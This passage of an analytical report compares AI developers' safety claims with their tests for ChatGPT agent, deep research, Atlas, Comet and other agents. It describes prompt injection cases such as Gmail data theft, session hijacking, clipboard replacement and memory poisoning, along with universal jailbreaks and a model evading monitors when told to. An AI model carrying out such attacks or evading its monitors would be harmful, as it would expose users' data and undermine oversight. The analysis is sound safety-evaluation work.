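A mailbox adds to the risk because it contains secrets worth stealing and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. An attacker therefore no longer has to hope that the agent will come across a particular web page.

In a February 2026 update, OpenAI let users connect deep research to any app or MCP source and restrict its web searches to trusted sites. OpenAI presented the restriction as a way to get better sources. It should also reduce the number of hostile pages the agent reads, but it would not protect the agent from hostile emails.

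The deep research card still has only its February 2025 date and doesn't mention connectors. OpenAI may well have tested them before release, but the card's results are for a product that couldn't access a mailbox. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing connector scores in the GPT-5.6 card. That card reports 65% resistance for GPT-5.1, which the AI Agent Index lists among the models available in ChatGPT agent. The score suggests that connectors needed a test of their own, but it isn't an estimate of everyday risk, because OpenAI may have chosen attacks that had worked on older models.

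The table shows what OpenAI reported for each later addition.

| Feature added later | Date | New tests in a card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's model in the API | 11 March 2025 | Yes, in the Operator card, without counts or rates |
| Lightweight deep research based on o4-mini | 24 April 2025 | None in the deep research card |
| Eleven connectors for deep research (beta) | 4 June 2025 | None in the deep research card |
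| Visual browser for research, through ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Yes, in the ChatGPT agent card |
| Any app or MCP source for deep research | 10 February 2026 | None in the deep research card |

### Atlas and Comet

Atlas had no card of its own, and its launch post referred to the ChatGPT agent card. According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quoted on launch day, the browser's agent mode couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, open other apps or the computer's files, use saved passwords or autofill data, or read ChatGPT's memories. Users could also run it logged out, so that it couldn't enter their accounts without specific approval.

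These limits are concrete and useful to a customer, but they show only what OpenAI intended the agent to be unable to do, not whether anyone tried to make it do those things.

The ChatGPT agent card fills only part of the gap. ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, whereas Atlas put an agent into a browser that people might use all day while already logged in to their accounts. The July tests therefore covered a terminal and connectors at most indirectly, and they didn't cover the setting that made Atlas riskier than its predecessor.

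Willison wrote that he wouldn't trust any browser agent until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating", and he asked for a detailed explanation of how Atlas resisted prompt injection. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published one the next day. OpenAI published its post about its automated attacker two months after the launch. A customer who wanted the full account had to combine a launch post, a help page, an executive's statement, a later blog post and a card for a different product.

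Perplexity's Comet, a competing browser agent, also lacked an agent-specific card. Its security was already being discussed publicly. When Willison tried Atlas by asking it to search his blog for posts about browser agents, the first result was about prompt injection in Comet. Such a report can show that an attack is possible, but not what Perplexity tested before launch or how many attacks its defences stopped.

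### What a limited release can reveal

OpenAI relied on limited releases for Operator, deep research and the API. It argued that testing can't reproduce everything that happens in real use, so a developer should start with a few users, watch closely, and fix problems before adding more. A small release also limits the damage. The argument is reasonable, but it is much stronger for an agent's own mistakes than for attacks.

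Suppose 2,000 people each give an agent ten tasks during a preview, for 20,000 tasks in all. OpenAI estimated that user confirmations cut Operator's original 13% error rate by about 90%. At that reduced rate, roughly one task in 100 would still go wrong, and the preview would produce about 200 mistakes to learn from. But if a prompt injection succeeds in only one task out of 50,000, the chance that the preview contains no successful injection is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. A full release with 100 million tasks would then have about 2,000 successful injections.

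The rate of attacks would probably rise after a preview, because attackers have little reason to plant instructions for an agent that hardly anyone uses and much more reason once millions of people have connected it to their email. A preview with few attacks is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, even if the developer's monitoring detects every attack.

A developer that relies on a preview should publish what it learned from it. Four months into Operator's preview, OpenAI published an addendum for o3 Operator with new scores on its earlier evaluations, but it did not report any prompt injections or misuse from real use. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI listed "broader user reach" as a new risk and wrote that it had expanded on the controls from Operator's preview. It did not describe what the preview had shown. OpenAI could have reported how often Operator's monitor paused the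 agent during the preview, and how many of those pauses were for real attacks.

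## Whether the stated conclusions matched the tests

OpenAI's broadest safety claim about ChatGPT agent was that users "cannot" cause severe biological harm in the ways OpenAI had considered. Its tests couldn't support a claim that strong, as OpenAI acknowledged later in the same system card. Most other conclusions in the launch documents were more modest, and some fit their evidence closely. In other cases, developers restated a careful result more loosely a few pages later, or compared a new model with an old one in terms that readers could mistake for an assessment of the new model on its own.

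### "Users cannot cause severe harm"

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want and which steps they would need to take. OpenAI based its biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent on a threat model with two main pathways. In one, a novice uses the agent to obtain or make a known biological threat and release it. In the other, the agent helps an expert do the same. OpenAI claimed that, with its safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model".

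The final words narrow the claim, since neither pathway covers chemical weapons or entirely new pathogens. Within the two pathways, though, "cannot" allows no exceptions. The supporting tests were the specialists' attacks, FAR.AI's 40 hours, the UK AI Security Institute's work, separate scores for the model and its monitors, and a study of novices. Testers had found seven universal attacks on early versions, and although OpenAI patched them, those successful attacks make the tests poor support for "cannot".

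Later in the card, OpenAI acknowledged "a risk of previously unknown universal jailbreaks being discovered after deployment". The two positions are hard to reconcile if both are taken literally, because such a jailbreak would give a user the help that the safeguards are meant to block.

OpenAI made the claim under the label "Robustness" and covered bans in a separate claim called "Enforcement", which starts from the case where harmful help has already reached the user. That makes a charitable reading harder to support, in which "cannot" could be taken to mean "is very unlikely to succeed before we stop them". That position would be reasonable, since a person who got dangerous help from the agent would still have to do the laboratory work before causing severe harm, and OpenAI might ban them first.

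The published tests would support a statement like this: "Before launch, we patched all seven universal attacks that the UK institute found. Others may exist. We expect that anyone using one to cause severe harm would need weeks or months, giving us a good chance of detecting them in that time."

OpenAI's third claim was that its security controls reduce the risk of someone stealing a version of the model that lacks safety training. The company described the controls, which include monitoring and restrictions on outgoing data, but published no test of them, so readers can't tell how well they would work against a skilled thief.

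### The argument for sufficiency

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", which allows some risk to remain. OpenAI therefore didn't need to say "cannot" to justify the launch. But the framework doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently minimized", so the company had to argue that the remaining risk was small enough.

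OpenAI's argument depends mainly on how long an attack would take. It expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use. The attacker would first have to find a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI thought would be hard, and then use it for that whole period without being banned and without OpenAI discovering and fixing it.

The long period helps the defender a lot if OpenAI has even a modest chance of catching the attacker each day. If that chance is 5% every day, the attacker would go uncaught for 60 days only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). But if it is 0.1%, the attacker would go uncaught for 60 days 94% of the time. OpenAI published nothing that would let a reader choose between these two rates.

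The daily chance could be low for an attacker who already has a working jailbreak. The argument treats jailbreaks, bans and patches as separate obstacles, but OpenAI used one classification of biological content to train the model, build the monitors and pick out accounts for human review. A request disguised well enough to fool the monitor might therefore also escape the system that flags accounts.

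Attackers are more likely to be detected while they are still searching for a jailbreak, because failed attempts are less well disguised. The UK institute set off many moderation flags while developing one of its later attacks, which supports this. An attacker who got a finished jailbreak from someone else would skip the search.

OpenAI tested its enforcement system by sending it the red teamers' traffic, and reviewers banned every red teamer who was active over two days. This shows that the system and its reviewers could recognise people who were trying hard to get forbidden material, but the test didn't measure how well or how quickly they would find one such person among ordinary users.

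The last part of the argument, fast patching, applies more narrowly. OpenAI wrote that it expected to find and respond to "publicly discovered" jailbreaks. It watched social media and ran a bug bounty, in which selected researchers tried to complete a series of steps with a single jailbreak strategy. Both are good ways to learn of jailbreaks that people are willing to reveal, but someone planning an attack has reason to keep a jailbreak secret. OpenAI also looked for jailbreaks in ordinary traffic, which could expose a secret one if the system flagged the conversation as dangerous.

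The argument still has merit, because an attacker would probably face several real difficulties, including practical laboratory work. But the evidence for each part of the argument is weaker than the conclusion requires, especially where the parts depend on the same monitors.

OpenAI also listed four smaller risks that it considered sufficiently minimised or low.

| Remaining risk | OpenAI's reason for accepting it | Relevant evidence in the card |
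|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about which biology content is dangerous, so some gets through | The policy errs on the side of refusing | More than a third of the reasoning monitor's flags on a difficult test set were false alarms |
| A user assembles dangerous information from small or harmless-looking pieces | Novices gained no "significant uplift" | The novice study, with two one-hour quizzes per person |
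| Dangerous details appear briefly while the agent works, before a monitor blocks the answer | The details are unlikely to be specific enough to cause harm | None cited |
| Vetted customers misuse a less restricted version | Strict access conditions and vetting | None cited, and the programme had not yet started |

The second row is a poor match. OpenAI was worried about users who ask for a little more detail each time or combine answers from different sessions. An hour with a quiz leaves little time to do either, and the study did not measure what a patient person could collect over several weeks.

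### The novice study

The study tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people without biology training answer questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI first tried the method with experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering subjects other than biology.

Participants had at least a day to get used to the agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes, one on abrin (a plant toxin) and one on anthrax (a bacterial disease). Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers. Participants had the agent for one quiz and could use search engines but no language model for the other. This comparison is fair because a real novice would also have search engines.

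| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Difference | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points | −3 to +15 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points | −13 to +11 points |

The intervals in the last column follow from the margins of error that OpenAI published for each average, and they are wide. The abrin quiz results are consistent with anything from a slight drop in scores with the agent to a rise of about a third.

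OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.6 means that the average person with the agent would score higher than about 73% of people without it. On the abrin quiz, that would be a gain of about 13 points. The observed gain corresponds to a d of roughly 0.26.

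OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, not whether it was greater than zero, and reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, only about one study in 20 would have found a gain as small as the one for abrin, and about one in 100 a gain as small as the one for anthrax. These high p-values are therefore evidence against a large effect, not just a failure to find one, although the abrin result is right at the usual borderline.

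The result is not evidence against a smaller effect. If the true effect on abrin were 0.3 standard deviations, the expected gain would be between six and seven points, close to the 5.8 that OpenAI found. A study this size would usually fail to distinguish such an effect from zero. OpenAI would have needed about 175 people in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

OpenAI first described the result accurately, writing that the agent "did not have a large effect" on participants' ability to answer the questions "in this experimental setting". When it later argued that the remaining risks were acceptable, it wrote that "novices were unable to gain significant uplift". That statement is defensible if "significant" means statistically significant, because the abrin gain was not. But most readers of a safety document will take the word to mean "large enough to matter". The study can't exclude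 a gain of 10 points on abrin, and nobody has shown that a gain of that size wouldn't matter.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in two parts of the card. It treated the launch as High capability as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the sufficiency argument, however, it took reassurance from a study too small to detect a moderate effect. Had it applied the same caution there, it would have written that a moderate effect remained possible.

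The averages may understate the weapons risk, which depends more on a few very successful users than on the average one. Judging from the margins of error, individual abrin scores seem to have varied about twice as much with the agent as without it (a standard deviation of around 27 points, compared with 13). If both groups followed a bell curve, about 18% of people with the agent would have scored above 75%, compared with about 1% of those without it. This is only a rough reconstruction, though, and the anthrax scores varied about equally in both groups, so the abrin group without the agent may just have been unusually uniform. Publishing the individual scores without the answers would settle the question and wouldn't help an attacker.

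Another small question is whether some results are missing. The figures fit a design in which 48 people took the abrin quiz with the agent and the anthrax quiz without it, while 38 did the reverse. If that was the design, five people's anthrax results with the agent are missing. Those people may have dropped out for ordinary reasons, but if they stopped because the agent kept refusing, leaving them out would make the agent look more useful than it was.

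The study also matches the threat model only loosely. OpenAI's detailed account of how someone might build a weapon concerned a known respiratory virus, but neither quiz was about a virus. The study tested novices, so it provides no evidence about the second pathway, in which the agent helps an expert. The seven specialists who used a version without refusals thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, so for those people the claim depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

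The same specialists, however, thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement to build a weapon, and that the model's errors could set back someone with some experience by months. The quiz scores may therefore overstate how much closer the agent brings a novice to causing harm.

Novices with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on a one-hour abrin quiz and 0.9 points lower on an anthrax quiz. Taken alone, the study suggests that a large effect is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. These two sentences could have replaced the stated conclusion of "no significant uplift".

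### Conclusions that stayed close to the tests

FAR.AI's conclusion in the same card is easier to defend. After describing the weaknesses it had found, it concluded that ChatGPT agent "appeared more resilient" to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way. A comparison needs less evidence than a claim that nobody can succeed. If the same people attack several models with similar methods and effort, their limits as attackers affect every result, so the ranking can still be informative.

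The card doesn't name the other models in the comparison or give their results. The conclusion that its model is more resistant than they are is properly limited, but it is hard to check. Readers also can't make much use of it without the names, because being more resistant than a group of weak models would mean little.

OpenAI limited its conclusion about deep research to one test. With its mitigations on, two of 1,166 prompt injection attempts succeeded, and OpenAI wrote, "The model performed well on this evaluation". It added that some real attacks would probably be more advanced than those in its test set and that some risk remained. The test left out data theft, but OpenAI claimed no more than the test showed.

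In the Operator card, OpenAI claimed that "all known cases were mitigated" for prompt injection. The claim is fair, despite the model's 23% susceptibility on the test scenarios, if "mitigated" means that no known attack both misled the model in a worrying way and got past the monitor. OpenAI limited the claim to known cases and wrote that it expected attackers to invent new ones.

OpenAI had less support for its claim that confirmations had reduced the risk from Operator's own mistakes by "approximately 90%". In the closest test in the card, which covered 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. Asking prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake and declines. If users caught three mistakes out of four, a 92% rate of asking would prevent about 69% of the harm (0.92 × 0.75). The 90% figure seems to depend on users almost never approving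 a mistake, but OpenAI did not report a test with real users who were busy or distracted.

The most useful response to incomplete testing in these documents was OpenAI's decision to release Operator to a small group of users first, citing the limits of its testing as a reason. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI responded to the possibility of unknown jailbreaks by predicting that it would catch offenders and patch flaws. That prediction needs its own evidence, whereas a small release reduces the possible damage even if the developer's expectations are wrong.

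### One claim each from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's help page gives the prompt injection success rate for its model Opus 4.8 as "less than 0.08%". This sounds like an upper limit for real use, but it seems to be the result of one browser test, in which one of 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. But they were grouped into 129 environments, and attempts in the same environment probably tend to succeed or fail together. Counting environments instead of attempts raises the upper limit to about 3.6%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic could have written: "With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts by professional red-teamers succeeded, in one of 129 environments." Anthropic gave users better guidance in November 2025, when it said that a 1% rate was still a meaningful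 risk, than it does on the help page.

Google's main claim about prompt injection for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was that it had trained the model to deal with the risk. There is no reason to doubt this, but the claim doesn't show how well the training worked, and the two web benchmarks in the model card cover only ordinary tasks.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent specialised training against prompt injection, but the model still complied with a third of the attacks that told it to fetch and send out sensitive data. A buyer who took the training as proof of protection would have been misled. Google's claim and the two benchmarks together support only the conclusions that Google trained its model to resist prompt injection and that the model performs well on web tasks. The benchmark scores do not measure its resistance to prompt injection.

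### Claims about GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI was making most of its main safety claims as comparisons. *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections, without giving a rate for either. Unlike a claim that a model "cannot" do something, a comparison isn't disproved by one successful attack. But it doesn't establish whether Astra is robust enough. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated as having Critical cybersecurity capability, and a more capable model can do more damage each time its safeguards fail, so a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee a lower risk.

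In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refused 59%. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, by a factor of almost five, which is a large improvement if the test was a fair comparison of the two models.

OpenAI's cyber jailbreak set may overstate Astra's improvement over Sol. Developers often build such sets from attacks that worked on earlier models, which makes those models look worse. OpenAI had explained this problem in its deep research card, where o3-mini scored lower than every other model on a set of difficult conversations because testers had selected conversations that o3-mini had failed on. If many of the cyber jailbreaks came from attacks on Sol, part of Astra's lead comes from the selection. The safest wording would give only the result: "On our cyber jailbreak set,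 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%."

The claim that Astra "is better aligned" than Sol warrants more caution. OpenAI's clearest evidence was a simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In the same overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

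These two findings could be connected, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved about a third less often than Sol (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67). For the improvement to disappear, the detection rate for Astra would have to be half the rate for Sol.

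Evasion seems unlikely to explain why monitors flagged Astra less often than Sol. OpenAI found evasion mostly when it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and it saw no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning. Other alignment tests pointed in the same direction as the simulation. Still, the overview doesn't explain what raised the flags, so a reader can't tell how much the loss of monitorability affects the comparison. A claim limited to what was tested would read: "In our simulation of internal coding work, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor, which may account for some of the difference."

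The evidence behind the claim also changed after the launch. On 22 September, 19 days after the overview, OpenAI (2026) noted in the full system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and included Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI was right to record the change. The appendix is the better basis for comparing Astra with a later model, because the original scores may come from older versions of the tests.

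The admission about monitoring is among the better conclusions in the overview. OpenAI specified that most of the evidence came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and didn't suggest that the model does this in normal use. OpenAI also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, which makes the finding more credible.

### From system cards to safety cases

A safety case could connect claims and tests more closely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured argument, which a system's makers can defend, that the system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries. The biological part of ChatGPT agent's card is already organized in a similar way, with a threat model, a few top-level claims, some evidence and a list of remaining risks. A full safety case would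 also have required OpenAI to show how each test supports each claim, which would have made the mismatch between two one-hour quizzes and weeks of patient questioning hard to miss.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This is a modest statement of intent, so it needs little evidence.

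OpenAI's guidelines would not have helped with the claims about ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI said they cover only reinforcement learning and not the deployment of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines include recording agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter and automatically pausing a training run when a monitor detects a serious problem. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator thezvi thought the full set of guidelines would be far better than current practice but was unsure whether it would be enough.

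Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) made the stronger claim that the company has introduced safety cases and evaluates at each stage, including public release, whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that its process can stop a release, but not that the arguments for the models it released were sound.

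### The internal Safeguards Report

OpenAI has a reasonable reply to much of this criticism of ChatGPT agent's card. It described the section on biological safeguards as a "public summary" of an internal Safeguards Report, which contained details that might help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, used the full report when it found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The decision may therefore have had much better support than the public can see, such as attacks on the patched product or tests of the model and monitors together.

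The full internal report makes the launch decision more credible, but it doesn't justify the wording. If the internal evidence was stronger, OpenAI could have said that the full report supported its conclusion, while limiting its public claims to what the public evidence supported. No confidential test could justify "cannot" while OpenAI also believed that unknown universal jailbreaks might exist.

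The people who judged the report worked for or oversaw OpenAI, which wanted to launch the agent. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The process may be careful, but the card doesn't mention anyone outside the company reading the report.

Readers can check quite a lot from the published material. They can use the margins of error to approximately reproduce the novice study's p-values and see that the study couldn't rule out a moderate effect. They can also compare the wording in different parts of the card, or notice that a test covers a different risk from the one OpenAI cites it for.

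Readers can't check whether the seven attacks failed against the launched product, how OpenAI set its internal thresholds for biological risk, or how long it takes to ban an attacker. Some of this should probably stay secret, since attackers who knew how long a ban usually takes could plan around it.

An outside body could read the full report in confidence and publish only its opinion on whether the tests support the conclusion. OpenAI had already given the UK institute its policy text and its monitors' reasoning, so secrecy alone doesn't seem to be an obstacle.

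## What testers found after launch

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to take over a user's session in the released version of ChatGPT agent, and its attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites they were logged in to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) dates the collaboration to July 2025, the month of the launch. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

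Early access to the agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team attacked the product after OpenAI released it. They found two ordinary software flaws, but at first thought an attacker couldn't use them because other security measures stood in the way. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) The team then got past those measures by combining the flaws with "agent hijacking". NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, uses this term for a prompt injection that diverts an agent to another task.

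OpenAI's system card covered this product, but its prompt injection scores measured only how often the model followed planted instructions, not flaws in the software around it. CAISI's attack needed both software flaws and a successful prompt injection. A team that knew only AI might have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security team might have found but dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did.

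CAISI's 50% is the success rate of one attack, refined by experts, against a complete product with its protections running. The card's finding that the model complied with a third of the hardest data theft attacks is an average over a set of attacks on the model alone, so the two rates aren't comparable. OpenAI published no end-to-end score for prompt injection, and CAISI's result is the nearest substitute.

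Almost everything public about this finding comes from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration in a few sentences and refers readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI's post omits the number of trials, the exact date of the fix, and whether CAISI tried to bypass it.

### Biological safeguards after the launch

The UK AI Security Institute also kept working after the launch, but OpenAI didn't say how many of the institute's vulnerability reports concerned the released agent. Some reports led OpenAI to make engineering changes to the product, some led it to correct how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the classifiers further.

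OpenAI also measured its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automated attacks. This is close to the retest missing from the card. But OpenAI didn't publish the score or say whether the set included the seven attacks from before the launch.

UK AISI has published little about its work on ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. It confirmed that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but left OpenAI to report the findings in its own post. No title in UK AISI's list of blog posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, is about these safeguards.

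The institute continued to find universal jailbreaks in other systems. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates them against "the best defended systems". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations, although every system they tested was still vulnerable. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

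These results support the card's warning that unknown universal jailbreaks might exist, and they make its claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm look even weaker. The need for six hours of expert work would stop most people, but not a skilled attacker prepared to spend the weeks or months that OpenAI's argument assumed. The results don't show that ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards failed, because they concern other versions and, in the last case, another kind of misuse.

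### Connectors that came after the card

The security company Radware found a weakness in a feature that OpenAI added to deep research after writing its card. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a single email could make the agent send personal data from a connected Gmail inbox to an attacker's server. The user only had to ask the agent to work through the inbox. A simple version of the attack succeeded about half the time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* reports that a refined version succeeded every time.

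OpenAI confirmed the flaw. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* cites a 2025 attack, apparently the same one, that worked in 50% of tests. In those tests, the user had asked the agent to check every source that could supply information. Such a broad request gives an agent more reason to follow an instruction in an email, so the attack may have worked less often with narrower requests.

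The Gmail connector appeared in OpenAI's release note of 4 June 2025. Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware published its findings on 18 September.

OpenAI's February card listed prompt injection as a risk, but OpenAI's tests left out data theft, and the product it tested couldn't read a mailbox. Radware's attack sent the data out through a web address, so OpenAI's rule restricting which addresses the agent could open either no longer applied or failed to stop it. Radware used Gmail as its example, but The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* reports that the researchers thought the same attack could work through Google Drive, Dropbox, SharePoint and other sources.

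OpenAI published the card for ChatGPT agent on 17 July, 29 days after Radware's report and before the patch. The card listed connectors as a feature but gave no score for attacks through them, although OpenAI had already received evidence of such an attack on a related product. Radware had sent its report through Bugcrowd, an outside bug bounty platform, so the staff preparing the card may not have known about it.

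Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that in September 2025, after the repair, Zvika Babo, one of the Radware researchers, reported new ways to steal data from services connected to ChatGPT. An attacker could also plant a lasting command in ChatGPT's memory, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, which says OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December. Babo's finding suggests that OpenAI was right to launch ChatGPT agent with memory off, and that turning it on would require a new test.

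OpenAI later described a safeguard against data leaks through web addresses. Embrace The Red welcomed it in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, but pointed out that it blocks one way for data to leave and that OpenAI doesn't claim it stops prompt injection. The safeguard protects only products whose developers use it.

### Browsers that had no card

Users began posting attacks on Atlas within two days of its launch on 21 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, describes one in which a web page made the agent replace what was on the user's clipboard with a malicious link. The user might later paste the link and end up on a site that steals passwords. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that researchers had also manipulated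 the agent with a few words in a Google Doc.

Neither article gives a success rate or reports a specific fix for these attacks. The demonstrations show that people could mislead Atlas in its first days, but not how often an ordinary user would have been in danger.

These findings are consistent with what OpenAI said at the time. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" and predicted that attackers would put considerable effort into it. He said OpenAI had done extensive red teaming and had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

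OpenAI's September post may help explain the "thousands of hours" of red teaming in the Atlas launch post. It mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing over three campaigns, all on biological safeguards. If the Atlas figure included those hours, much of the total was unrelated to hostile web pages.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that when a user asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise a web page, it could carry out commands hidden in the page and expose data such as the user's emails. Perplexity shipped fixes in July and August 2025, but Brave later reported that they didn't fully prevent the attack. Brave also found that commands hidden in images could have a similar effect. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes the possible damage more broadly, including that an attacker could act in a user's email or banking session. Comet had no agent-specific card, so outsiders can't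 tell whether Perplexity missed the flaw in testing or didn't test for it.

### Protections that ordinary browsers already had

Some flaws that outsiders found had little to do with attacks on a model. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) compared eight agents with the ordinary browsers they were built on, and counted only risks that a person using the ordinary browser would not have faced. They made 15 measurements on each agent and found 30 privacy concerns, with at least one in every agent.

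Seven of the 30 concerns are that an agent sends data to a model on someone else's servers. Many users would consider this a property of the product and not a flaw. The other 23 include at least one for every agent.

| Agent | All concerns | Concerns other than a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Browserbase Director | 7 | 6 |
| Browser Use | 5 | 5 |
| ChatGPT agent | 4 | 3 |
| Claude computer use | 4 | 3 |
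| Amazon Nova Act | 4 | 3 |
| Claude for Chrome | 2 | 1 |
| Perplexity Comet | 2 | 1 |
| Google Project Mariner | 2 | 1 |

Ukani and colleagues found three problems with ChatGPT agent. It showed no warning on a known phishing page, accepted all cookies when a page demanded a choice, and in one case worked out the user's postcode and gave it to a website. The red teaming that OpenAI reported for the agent did not cover missing phishing warnings. The version had also changed since launch, as Ukani and colleagues list the agent's model as GPT-5, whereas OpenAI described the launch model as a relative of o3.

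The postcode result is closer to something OpenAI had tested by hand, but the agent's eight passes were too few to rule out an occasional leak like this one.

Claude computer use shared more personal data than Claude for Chrome. The researchers tested it with Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the one it launched with. After they gave it details of an invented user, it entered her email address, login details, race and sexual orientation on a shopping site that didn't need them. Claude for Chrome shared only her age and postcode, and only when the page hid a price until they were entered. The pages contained forms but no hidden commands, so a prompt injection test might have missed this behaviour.

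Six of the eight agents, including ChatGPT agent and Comet, lacked phishing warnings. Perplexity patched Comet 39 days after the report, Amazon paid a bounty, and Google gave the report its second-highest priority. OpenAI dismissed the report after one day. It had some grounds for this, because ChatGPT agent was the only agent that didn't click a link to the phishing page when the user hadn't told it to go there.

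In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested a more basic protection, the same-origin policy, in the latest stable versions of seven browsers with AI assistants (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). The policy stops one website from reading another's data in the same browser, so a hostile page can't read a bank statement that is open beside it. An agent that can see both sites may carry data from one to the other.

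Testers demonstrated a theft of data between sites in Atlas's agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for a similar attack, provided that a prompt injection succeeded first. The study therefore measures how much damage a successful injection can do, while the developers' attack success rates measure how often one succeeds. Readers need both measures, because if 1% of injections succeed in each of two browsers but only one browser then stops data from passing between sites, their risks are very different.

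Some developers had other safeguards to limit the damage. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks its agent from sensitive sites such as banks, and that Google describes a system for restricting its agent to sites related to the task. They said it was unclear how well Google's system would work against hostile content.

OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Bug bounty programmes often need to require a complete attack, since they would otherwise receive many theoretical complaints. But this requirement fits poorly with OpenAI's view that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. If some injections will always succeed, much of the protection comes from limiting what they can do afterwards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to focus on reducing risk and limiting impact, according to CyberScoop's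 *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*.

### What a finding proves

The launch documents covered these products and features very unevenly.

| Finder and date | Product and feature | Developer's response | Coverage in the launch document |
|---|---|---|---|
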